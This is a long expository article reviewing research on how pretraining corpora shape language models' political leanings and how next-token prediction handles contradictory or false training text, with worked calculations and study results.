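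To combine the statements into one score per policy, the researchers weighted each by the strength of the model's answer. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on one welfare statement and −0.2 on another. The plain average is 0.3. The weighted one is

(0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6

The weighting keeps a model's wavering answers from drowning out its firm ones, but it also makes the overall stance look stronger.

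Each model and each dataset has eight scores. The researchers compared them with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across the pairs of models and datasets, r averaged 0.88. The lowest correlation, 0.66, was between Pythia and the Pile. It is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced it. Pythia exists only as a base model, and its answers were erratic.

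### What eight issues can show

With only eight policies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and even one of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98. Testing several pairs of models and datasets adds little evidence beyond what one pair would give, because all the pairs use the same eight policies and the datasets closely resemble one another.

The choice of policies causes a bigger problem. The left supports four of them and opposes the other four. A model with a uniform left lean might score 0.3 on each of the first four and −0.3 on each of the others. Such a model would have learned nothing about how the corpus differs from issue to issue. Its lean would be as strong on migration, where the documents are nearly evenly split, as on the environment, where they split three to one. Its scores would still have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile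 and 0.91 with RefinedWeb.

So an average of 0.88 is no better than a uniform lean would achieve. The result shows that models and corpora point in the same direction on most of the eight policies. If each stance came from the documents about that issue, we would also expect models to track the corpus issue by issue, which the result doesn't show. An easy test would be to reverse the scores on the four policies that the left opposes, so that a positive number always means "left", and correlate again. The uniform model would then have eight identical scores, so its correlation with the corpus would be undefined.

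A correlation also doesn't measure how strong a stance is. If the model's scores were ±0.03 instead of ±0.3, r would be the same. After training on the Pile, a model that reproduced the balance of the documents would score 0.54 on environmental protection. One that always agreed would score 1, and one that barely leaned might score 0.05. All three could correlate highly with the corpus, so a high correlation can't show whether models copy the split in their data, exaggerate it or understate it.

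Finally, the documents and the questionnaire partly cover different topics. In the first version of the study, the pretraining corpora came out against an open foreign policy and the base models came out in favour. The researchers looked into this mismatch and found that the questionnaire's statements mostly concerned the European Union, while the documents were about the Middle East, Ukraine, Guantanamo and American trade. With new labelling models and a new prompt, RefinedWeb and the Pile also come out in favour, as the table shows. This improves the match, but it shows that a corpus's stance can reverse when the labelling changes.

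### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues use more and narrower questions. Their study builds on a survey in which political scientists asked the public about 32 Supreme Court rulings in plain language, with between 1,500 and 2,158 people answering each question. One question was whether states could ban in-person worship during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29.0 percent of Democrats.

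The researchers asked eight models the same questions in six formats, five times each, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court. They then searched five corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for documents that matched keywords for each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. The researchers used the average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the corpus's position on the case. In Dolma, the search found between 57 and 2,005 documents per case.

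This gives 32 numbers for each model, corpus and group of people. The results are clearest for two versions of OLMo, an ancestor of Olmo 3, because they are the only models in the study that were compared with the exact corpus they trained on, Dolma. The correlation with Dolma was 0.63 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.57 for the version trained only on example answers, both highly significant. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the public, or with Democrats or Republicans separately.

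One significant correlation and one non-significant one don't prove that a model is closer to its corpus than to the public, because the difference between them may itself be due to chance. The two correlations also aren't independent, since both involve the same model, and the corpus and the public may agree with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which takes this overlap into account. If r₁₂ is the model's correlation with the corpus, r₁₃ its correlation with the public and r₂₃ the correlation between corpus and public, then for n questions

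t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₂₃)³ ) ]

where m is the average of r₁₂ and r₁₃, and

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

With 32 cases, t has to be greater than about 2 for the difference between two correlations to be significant. Llama 3 70B, for example, correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats. If RedPajama and Democrats correlate at 0.3, t is only 0.28, so there is no reason to think the model is closer to one than to the other. Under the same assumption, a model that correlates at 0.57 with its corpus would have to correlate with the public at just under 0.2 or lower for the difference to be significant.

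Both OLMo models and GPT-4o passed the test because they were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the human groups. This partly answers the objection about a uniform lean. If these models had merely picked up a general sympathy for the left, they should have matched Democrats about as well as they matched Dolma.

Other models fit the pattern less well. T0, an older model trained on a version of C4, correlated significantly only with the public, but the Williams test found no significant difference between that correlation and T0's correlations with Democrats or any of the corpora. The test showed only that T0 was closer to the public than to the Court. BLOOMZ, trained on text in many languages, matched none of the corpora associated with it. Xu and colleagues suspect that its non-English text contains a different mix of opinions, but they did not test this.

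GPT-4o's result is also odd because OpenAI has never disclosed the model's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much of Dolma it includes. The most likely explanation is that large English web corpora have so much in common that a model trained on one will also resemble the others. If so, the match reflects English web text in general more than any one developer's choices.

The document ratings are the weakest part of the study. A person who rated some of the same documents agreed with Llama moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (two people who both rated 20 documents reached 0.76). But some of the averages are hard to believe. Dolma's documents on two rulings about access to Donald Trump's tax records average about 1.5 out of 5, close to the strongest possible opposition, although about 85 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of the public agreed with the Court.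 On *Jones v. Mississippi*, which made it easier to sentence juveniles to life without parole, the documents average 4.0 in favour, although only 22 percent of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

These figures would be surprising in any corpus that leans left. Perhaps many of the documents merely report what a politician or a prosecutor did, and Llama wrongly labelled them as supportive or opposed. The researchers tested robustness by repeatedly dropping a fifth of the documents and recalculating the averages. The averages were stable, but this check would not catch the labelling error, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time also gives stable averages.

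### Could something else explain the match?

A third factor that influenced both the document scores and the model scores would make them correlate even if the models had learned none of their stances from the documents.

The labeller is one candidate. Language models rated the documents in both studies, and Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B both to rate the corpora and as one of the eight models tested. If models of that generation tend to favour certain propositions whatever the context, that tendency would affect both the ratings and the answers. An older study, *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024), found that the model it tested leaned left of human labellers when judging news articles, and that this lean varied by topic. The variation matters because an error that differs by topic can create or hide a correlation, whereas a constant error would shift all the corpus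 scores equally and leave the correlation unchanged.

Post-training could also explain the models' stances. All eight models in the Supreme Court study had been through it, and the post-training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined lean left more heavily than the pretraining data. When both stages lean the same way, we can't tell from a finished assistant's answers which one was responsible. Xu and colleagues found no match with OLMo's post-training data, but this is weak evidence because one of the two post-training sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10.

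Ceron and colleagues reply that base models already lean the same way as post-trained ones, and that other researchers have had limited success in shifting models' political leanings through post-training. They conclude that pretraining probably plays the main part. Their first point is stronger because base models have had no post-training. But the measurements are also worst for base models, and Pythia, one of the clearest tests of pretraining alone, has the weakest correlation.

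A third possibility is that the match is real but not specific to a model's own training data. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average across the eight policies, so a model trained on the Pile should match Dolma 3 nearly as well as it matches the Pile. Showing that a model follows its own data requires corpora that differ. The five corpora in the Supreme Court study differ a little, since C4 and the Pile are less similar to the other three. T0 matched C4, its own pretraining corpus, best of the five, but the correlation was not significant.

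Both teams accept that they have found a correlation, not a cause. Testing whether the documents cause the models' lean would require an experiment that changes the documents and keeps the rest of training the same. Still, the correlations make it harder to argue that the lean comes entirely from companies' deliberate choices in post-training, because the pretraining text already leans the same way.

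### Models and the public

The models' mismatch with the public is less surprising given that a small minority writes most of the argument on the web. Xu and colleagues found that the five corpora, like the models, differed from the survey respondents.

Earlier comparisons suggest the same. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave language models questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that the answers over-represented the views of some demographic groups and under-represented those of others. Durmus and colleagues found similar distortions using surveys from other countries. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that later studies found such measurements unstable and very sensitive to the form of the question.

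It makes a particularly large difference whether a model is asked to answer as a member of a group or to estimate how the group would answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, took 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. They questioned GPT-4o-mini about each group in two ways. In the first, they had it answer 20 times as a member of the group, such as a very liberal white woman. In the second, they asked it once what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

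The second method came closer to the real distribution of opinion in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The two methods differed most in how well they captured disagreement among people. When the model answered as individuals, the standard deviation of its answers, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.423 lower than that of real respondents. Twenty simulated very liberal white women gave nearly the same answer, whereas real ones would have differed. When the model estimated percentages, the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high.

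This evidence comes from one small model, GPT-4o-mini. The survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training data runs to October of that year, so the model could have learned from published summaries of the results. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the data included figures for groups as specific as theirs, but they can't rule it out.

Their result also changes how to read the Supreme Court study, in which Xu and colleagues prompted models for an opinion and made them pick one of two options. A model can do badly on that comparison and still give a fair estimate of how the public divides when asked for one. GPT-4o-mini had evidently learned a good deal about how far Americans disagree, but most of that information was missing from its answers when it had to respond as one person.

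## What does next-word prediction do with two answers to one question?

Correlations between corpora and models can't show what training does with documents that contradict each other, but the training objective partly explains it. Pretraining scores each prediction with a formula called the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Calculus shows that the loss on contradictory text is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the text in similar contexts, which researchers call frequency matching. Real models depart from this baseline, and the most careful experiment on whether they do so in the direction of the truth uses mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions.

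### The prediction with the lowest loss

Suppose that in the town arguing about fluoride, 1,000 documents contain the words "Fluoridation is a", and the next word is "good" in 700 of them and "bad" in the other 300. Suppose also that each word is one token. The loss on a document is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

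If nothing else in the documents helps to predict the word, the model can do no better than use the same probabilities for all 1,000. Let p now stand for the probability of "good", so that "bad" gets 1 − p. The average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

dL/dp = −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p)

The slope is zero when 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, which gives p = 0.7. It is negative below that value and positive above it, so 0.7 is the minimum. Here are some values, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

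| Probability of "good" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

A model that overstates the majority answer's share by giving it a probability of 0.9 has a higher loss than one that gives each answer 0.5. At a probability of 1, the loss would be infinite, because 300 documents contain a word to which the model gave zero probability. So training on this loss does not push the model to predict only the majority answer.

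The same holds for any number of answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the standard proof that the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's own. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical. The constant is the entropy of the text, here 0.611 nats, which is the loss that remains because the answers disagree and that no model can reduce without further information. According to *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024), the loss over many contexts reaches its lower bound only if the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies in every context.

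Evidence appears nowhere in the formula. If the 300 documents are right and the 700 wrong, the best prediction is still 0.7.

### Why context matters

Now suppose that 200 of the documents are news articles, of which 180 have "good" and 20 "bad", and that the other 800 are forum posts, which divide 520 to 280. The totals are the same as before. But a model that can tell a news article from a forum post now has two predictions to make, and the best ones are 180/200 = 0.9 and 520/800 = 0.65. The loss is 0.325 nats on the news articles and 0.647 on the forum posts, so the average is

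0.2 × 0.325 + 0.8 × 0.647 ≈ 0.583

This is lower than 0.611. Training therefore pushes the model to use any clue that separates the two kinds of document, even though nobody labels them. Such a model has no single stance on fluoridation, because a prompt that reads like the opening of a news story gets 0.9 and one that reads like a forum post gets 0.65.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its imaginary authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without saying who had written what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent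 with a B author, and 36 percent only with an author who believed both, so the network had reproduced the mix of authors. Within an article, it usually kept to one author's beliefs, and a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98 percent accuracy.

Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any of the propositions. The model has learned what each kind of author would write next. Andreas also points out that real documents are messier, because people write to achieve something rather than to list propositions.

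The gain from reading the context can be far larger than in the fluoride example. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives this gain for a corpus in which some documents always give the true answer and the others give a random one. With ten possible answers and half the documents truthful, its formulas give a lowest possible loss of 1.68 nats for a model that can't tell the two kinds of document apart and 1.15 for one that can. A model might tell them apart by an earlier mistake in the same document. Next-word prediction can therefore push a model to track which texts are reliable, but it doesn't push the model to write only what would appear in the reliable ones.

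### Describing a dispute and taking part in it

All 1,000 documents so far take a side, and none contains the sentence "Fluoridation is a disputed policy". If 50 documents containing it are added, about 67 percent of the 1,050 documents say "good" (700), 29 percent say "bad" (300) and 5 percent say "disputed" (50). A frequency-matching model will therefore mention the dispute in roughly one answer out of 20.

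That figure would be the same whether the other 1,000 documents split 500 to 500 or 990 to 10. The split affects how the model divides its probability between "good" and "bad", but only the number of texts that describe the disagreement affects how often the model describes it.

A model that nearly always predicted "disputed" would have a high loss in pretraining. If it assigned probabilities of 0.9 to "disputed", 0.07 to "good" and 0.03 to "bad", its average loss would be 2.78 nats, compared with 0.77 for the best prediction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would make no factual errors, but it would fail at the basic task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the text.

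Context can make a model more likely to describe the dispute. Suppose 36 of the 50 descriptive documents are encyclopedia articles, 10 are news stories and 4 are forum posts, and no encyclopedia article takes a side. The best probability for "disputed" is then close to 1 after an encyclopedic opening, 10/210 or about 5 percent in news, and 4/804 or 0.5 percent on the forum. The same model can therefore summarize the argument fairly when it writes in an encyclopedic style and still give a flat opinion when it writes like a forum post.

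The choice of filter therefore matters more than the left-right counts suggest. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier roughly quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style text. Such text is more likely to say that people disagree, so a filter could make a model better at describing disputes without changing the ratio of one side to the other. But descriptive text can also be wrong. If 50 articles present a settled finding as open, a frequency-matching model will reproduce their false balance just as faithfully.

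### How closely do real models match frequencies?

The answer in the fluoride example depends on one word, but people can express the same answer in many ways. A model might get the probabilities of individual tokens right and still give "yes, it's safe", "it is" and "there's no danger" too much weight in total. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this on trivia and mathematics questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, on the questions where its confidence is 70 percent, the largest group's answer is right 70 percent of the time.

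In more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by small changes to a model's predictions that reduce the loss. If a model gives 70 percent of its probability to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of those answers reduces the loss, so training should make that change. For this to work, the model must have some estimate of how its answers will divide before it writes the first word. Calibration often failed when models reasoned step by step, and many post-trained models were overconfident.

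These results make it plausible that models match frequencies at the level of meaning, but they don't establish this for disputed claims. Trivia questions have a correct answer to check against, and calibration is a weaker property than matching. A model that assigned a probability of 0.7 to every fluoride document, whether news or forum, would be perfectly calibrated but would miss the difference between the two sources. Kalai and colleagues note that even a model that assigned equal probability to every possible text would pass their calibration test.

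A more direct test is to train a model on two answers and look at what it predicts. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) generated biographies of 2,000 invented people, with a second version for half of them that changed one fact, either the university or the employer. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 XL and three other open models on these biographies. On prompts about the conflicting facts, the entropy of GPT-2 XL's predictions rose toward 1 in its last layers, while it fell toward 0 in a copy trained without the second versions. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, so if the paper measures entropy in bits, the result is close to what frequency matching predicts.

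*The One-Word Census* (2026) looks like strong evidence on the other side. It collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, and the most common answer in each category averaged 63 percent of the total. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in general text, that share would have been 12 percent. In the vegetable category, "carrot" made up 92 percent of the 828 answers, while "potato" appeared only 4 times, even though it is the more frequent word.

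That rules out a crude kind of frequency matching, in which models favour words that are common overall. It is weaker evidence about matching in context, because people asked to name a vegetable may well say "carrot" far more often than they write it elsewhere, and word counts from general text can't show this.

A model's answers may also be more concentrated than its training text for two other reasons. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can magnify small differences in frequency. The analysis covers systems that recommend products and videos, so its relevance to argument is a guess. Decoding, the step that turns a model's predictions into text, can also hide a split. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) points out that a rule that always outputs the most likely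 text can't reproduce a distribution with more than one answer.

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of human text, but a model writing a long answer has to continue from its own words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors build up as it does so. Earlier work that the paper cites found that models' predictions became less certain than they should be as the generated text grew longer. A model could therefore match the corpus on the first word after "Fluoridation is a" and diverge from it over the next three paragraphs.

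### What the baseline leaves out

The derivation assumes that many documents share one context. In a real corpus, almost every passage longer than a sentence or two is unique, so only one token follows it. Matching the frequencies in each exact context would mean memorising the corpus, and it would not help with a prompt that nobody has written before. A model's prediction for a new prompt depends on which documents it treats as similar, which the loss formula doesn't determine. The prediction for a question about fluoride in Ohio might draw on text about fluoride in general, on text about Ohio politics, or on arguments about vaccines that use the same vocabulary.

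Another limit of the formula is that it uses only the ratio of documents, so 7 against 3 gives the same answer as 700 against 300. But a real model has to store what it learns, and it learns rare things poorly. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many documents in FineWeb-Edu contained the answer to each of several factual questions. A small model trained on that corpus was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones.

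In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that learning can be close to all or nothing. They mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 percent of the training data, but about 80 percent of the facts when they made up 40 percent. Below the threshold where recall jumped, longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

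Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model's capacity is limited, so training uses it for whatever reduces the loss most, and the model does not learn a fact that appears too rarely relative to everything else. The minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as models grow. In their measurements it was proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

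This limit hardly matters for a national argument about abortion, because the text is plentiful and the positions take little space to store. It could matter for a dispute in one town, or for a minority's detailed reasons rather than its conclusion. A model that can't store the details would presumably reproduce some broader pattern, such as what people usually say about public health measures. Gu and colleagues tested unrelated biographical facts, which are harder to compress than arguments with a common theme, so their thresholds don't apply directly to arguments.

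Repeating documents changes each answer's share of the training data, because every copy adds to the loss. Suppose 300 documents call fluoridation bad and 700 call it good, and a quality classifier selects 100 of the first group and none of the second for the sevenfold repetition that Olmo 3's developers gave their best pages. "Bad" would then occur 200 + 700 = 900 times, and the best predicted probability of "good" would drop from 0.7 to 700/1,600, or 0.44, even though most authors wrote "good".

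Gu and colleagues also report that removing almost half of the biographies, without changing their total share of the training data, raised a model's accuracy on the full set from near zero to about 40 percent. Each remaining biography appeared more often and passed the threshold. By the same logic, a small model might learn more from a campaign that repeats five talking points than from an equally large literature with 500 different arguments.

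### When one of the two answers is correct

Frequency matching treats true and false answers alike. Yet many researchers have observed that models trained on contradictory text tend to favour the correct answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether the training objective itself produces this preference. The main experiment uses 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on this corpus, with four runs at each of four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

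The conditions differed in the kind of error. For example, the correct answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. In the random condition, a step goes wrong unpredictably, and the answer might be 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. For expansions, the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

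To measure a preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and computed

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible errors]

Each problem occurs once with each kind of solution, so a model that matches these frequencies scores exactly 50 percent. The table gives this percentage for both conditions and two measures that count only the single error in the corpus.

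| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors (%) | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus (%) | Random errors: pairs where the correct solution wins (%) | Consistent rule: share against its one error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

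When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, a modest preference. The figure was 59.4 percent with a second corpus, in which each problem appears with only one solution. There was no preference for the correct solution at any model size when the wrong ones followed the consistent false rule.

Small models spread probability over strings they have never seen, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred falsehood. On a related corpus with no false rule, where the score should be 100 percent, the smallest model reached only 64.1 percent and the largest 99.7. In the consistent condition, scores fall below 50 percent mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, scores ranged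 from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference for truth

Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer. That comparison favours the correct answer whenever an error can take several forms. The problems in the main experiment had 12 possible errors on average. A frequency-matching model that can't predict which error will appear gives 50 percent to the correct solution and divides the other 50 among the 12 errors, about 4 percent each. The correct solution then gets 92 percent of the probability in each pairwise comparison, even though the model gives correct and wrong solutions equal total probability.

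In the table, the excess over 50 at 86 million parameters is 9.0 points by the full count, 27.6 points against the single error in the corpus, and 37.4 points by the share of pairs won. Smaller models show a large preference on the pairwise measures but none on the full count.

The same problem arises outside mathematics. There is one accurate account of how the Twin Towers fell and many conspiracy theories. A model that merely divides its probability among the theories could appear to have good judgement on a test that compares the accurate account with only one of them.

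### The explanations that Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from its original hypothesis. Minimising the loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. A correct procedure is compact because one rule covers thousands of problems, whereas random errors must be stored separately. The more complicated a false system is, therefore, the greater its disadvantage should be.

The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which several false rules competed. The correct solution won 47 percent of pairs with one false rule and 79 percent with two. The increase arose only because the second rule divided the false answers. In the full count, the correct solution's share was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two. Krestnikov had taken the increase as a sign that the extra complexity put the false side at a disadvantage.

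A cleaner test used a single false rule for multiplication that adds a number from a table of 1 to 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when compared with the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when compared with all possible errors. Krestnikov now uses both experiments to show how a pairwise measure can mislead, and keeps compression only as a motivation. The current version also drops the claims that the preference exists at every size and that consistent errors do better than chance because they are simpler.

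Consistency doesn't always protect a false rule. The table with a single entry is a consistent false rule, but the correct solution held 55.6 percent against it, and 62.6 percent in the smallest model. This result is still unexplained, though it may be partly because the rule gets only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct.

The best remaining candidate is predictability. In later experiments, Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. The correct solution's share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent when the errors were random and 49.3 to 50.7 percent when they followed a consistent rule. It fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent when the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error appeared, a pattern the models could learn.

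This last drop is hard to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still received 65.1 percent of the probability shared between it and the error that the pattern selected. The models may simply have given the correct answer less probability, and they trained on different problems from the models in the random condition. Architecture may also matter, because these larger models used a newer design, and a model of 413 million parameters with the older design split the probability almost evenly (51.2 percent).

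### From arithmetic to public disputes

The contrast suggests a difference between scattered mistakes and organised doctrine. People who misremember a date get it wrong in many ways, and nothing in the context predicts which wrong date they will give. A movement with a fixed account of events is more like the consistent rule, because someone who has read part of the account can predict the rest. If the analogy holds, pretraining should discount the mistakes a little but not the doctrine.

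How often an answer appears would then matter far more for the doctrine than for random errors. In runs with the smallest model, Krestnikov varied how often the consistent false rule appeared. When it supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent of pairs. These percentages count how often the model preferred the false answer, so a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would score 100 percent in both cases. Random errors didn't take over in the same way. With four of them for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct solution 20 percent of the probability, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36 percent.

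Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by taking 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and making a false copy with fixed substitutions, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on an equal mix, models preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of new pairs. The test didn't correct for the false copies being longer on average, but its results give no sign that the models filtered out the false geography.

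These experiments don't test opinions. Every mathematics problem has a correct answer that a model can work out from the problem itself, which is why truth can have an advantage. The question of whether abortion should be legal has no comparable answer. Both sides hold coherent positions, so the closest match in these experiments is the consistent rule, where the model favors whichever answer is more frequent. For an open empirical question, a model would have to weigh studies against each other, and nothing in the experiments resembles that.

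The design also removes most of what distinguishes the sides in a public dispute. Right and wrong solutions have the same format and apparent source, whereas real claims come with signs of who is speaking, and models may give more weight to formal writing. A false doctrine also appears alongside text that contradicts it. A theory that the Moon landings were fake conflicts with pages about lunar rocks, rocket engines and Soviet tracking stations. When Krestnikov added cross-checks that linked consistent false solutions to other mathematics, the correct solution won 60.5 percent of pairs at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4. Nobody has measured the full share for this condition, so this pairwise result only suggests that a model might favor a doctrine less when its training text also includes the facts the doctrine contradicts.

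## Does the majority win, or the side that sounds more reliable?

In the town arguing about fluoride, one side can be louder than the other for several reasons. More people may have written in its favour, or websites may have copied a few of its texts many times. Its supporters may write more vehemently, with insults, capital letters and no admission of doubt. Its texts may also carry more authority because they read like newspaper reports or come from a health department.

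Under frequency matching, the number of texts decides the outcome, and a copy counts as much as a new text. Experiments suggest that authority also affects what a model learns. Nobody appears to have tested whether forceful wording does.

Some of the experiments train a model on conflicting texts and then question it without showing it those texts, so they measure what the model has learned. Others put the texts in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompt experiments take less compute and resemble how a chatbot uses search results, but their findings may not hold for pretraining.

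### The number of documents

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave the right answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The researchers varied the share of each kind. Both kinds came in many styles, from social media posts to academic prose.

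When 10 percent of the texts were wrong, the models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half the texts were wrong, and to more than 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent were. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure for all mixtures from 50 percent upward, which doesn't fit its detailed results.)

Another 25 to 35 percent of the answers matched neither version. If we exclude these, taking 30 percent as typical, the wrong answer made up roughly 7 to 13 percent of the rest, then 39 to 47 percent, then 79 to 91 percent. These shares are close to frequency matching for the first three mixtures. The share was lower than frequency matching would predict when all the texts were wrong, presumably because the models had learned the right answers in their original pretraining.

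The share of answers that matched neither version hardly changed when the mixture of training texts changed. Churina and colleagues conclude that the models switched from one answer to the other without becoming less certain. This is weak evidence about whether a model can learn that a claim is disputed, because each training text gave a single answer without describing any disagreement, and the unmatched answers included malformed ones.

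How often a fact appears in training only partly determines whether a model retains it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces a model's knowledge back to its pretraining text, found that the model recalled frequent facts better overall. But the model also forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in a stretch of training, and it learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

### Copies

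Much of what looks like agreement in the news is copying. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a program to compare the wording of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, and it linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated pieces. Another 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared text such as login pages. Even so, the true share of copies is probably higher than 18.9 percent, because the sample was missing the matching versions of many articles.

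The deduplication program recognised 92 percent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. If a campaign had a chatbot rewrite its press release 60 times, similar software would probably let through all 60 versions.

Metales and colleagues also tested the effect of copied reports in training. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a simulated stream of news in which each lie appeared in an original report and ten copies. The model absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83 percent when it trained only on the first report of each claim. The difference could be due to chance.

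This doesn't show that copies are harmless in pretraining. The procedure stored accepted claims and trained on them again later, so the model could be trained on even a "single" report several times. The test also recorded only whether the lie had become the model's top answer, not how much further the copies raised its probability. Where two answers compete, that extra probability could determine which one becomes the top answer.

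### Newspapers against social media

In the main experiment on style, Li, Cao and colleagues (*Formality is Favored*, 2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject and an employer. They then made a second version of each person with all five details changed. One version appeared in five texts written like newspaper articles, and the other in five written like social media posts.

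After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these texts, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a short, plain statement of each version. Both versions had appeared equally often, so a model unaffected by style should favour each about half the time. Llama favoured the newspaper version in 60.7 percent of cases. In a similar test, it favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5 percent of cases.

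| Detail | Newspaper over social media (%) | Newspaper over novel (%) | Correct over poor spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 77.6 | 80.1 | 74.5 |
| Birthplace | 58.5 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| University | 61.3 | 62.6 | 54.4 |
| Degree subject | 53.7 | 63.7 | 48.1 |
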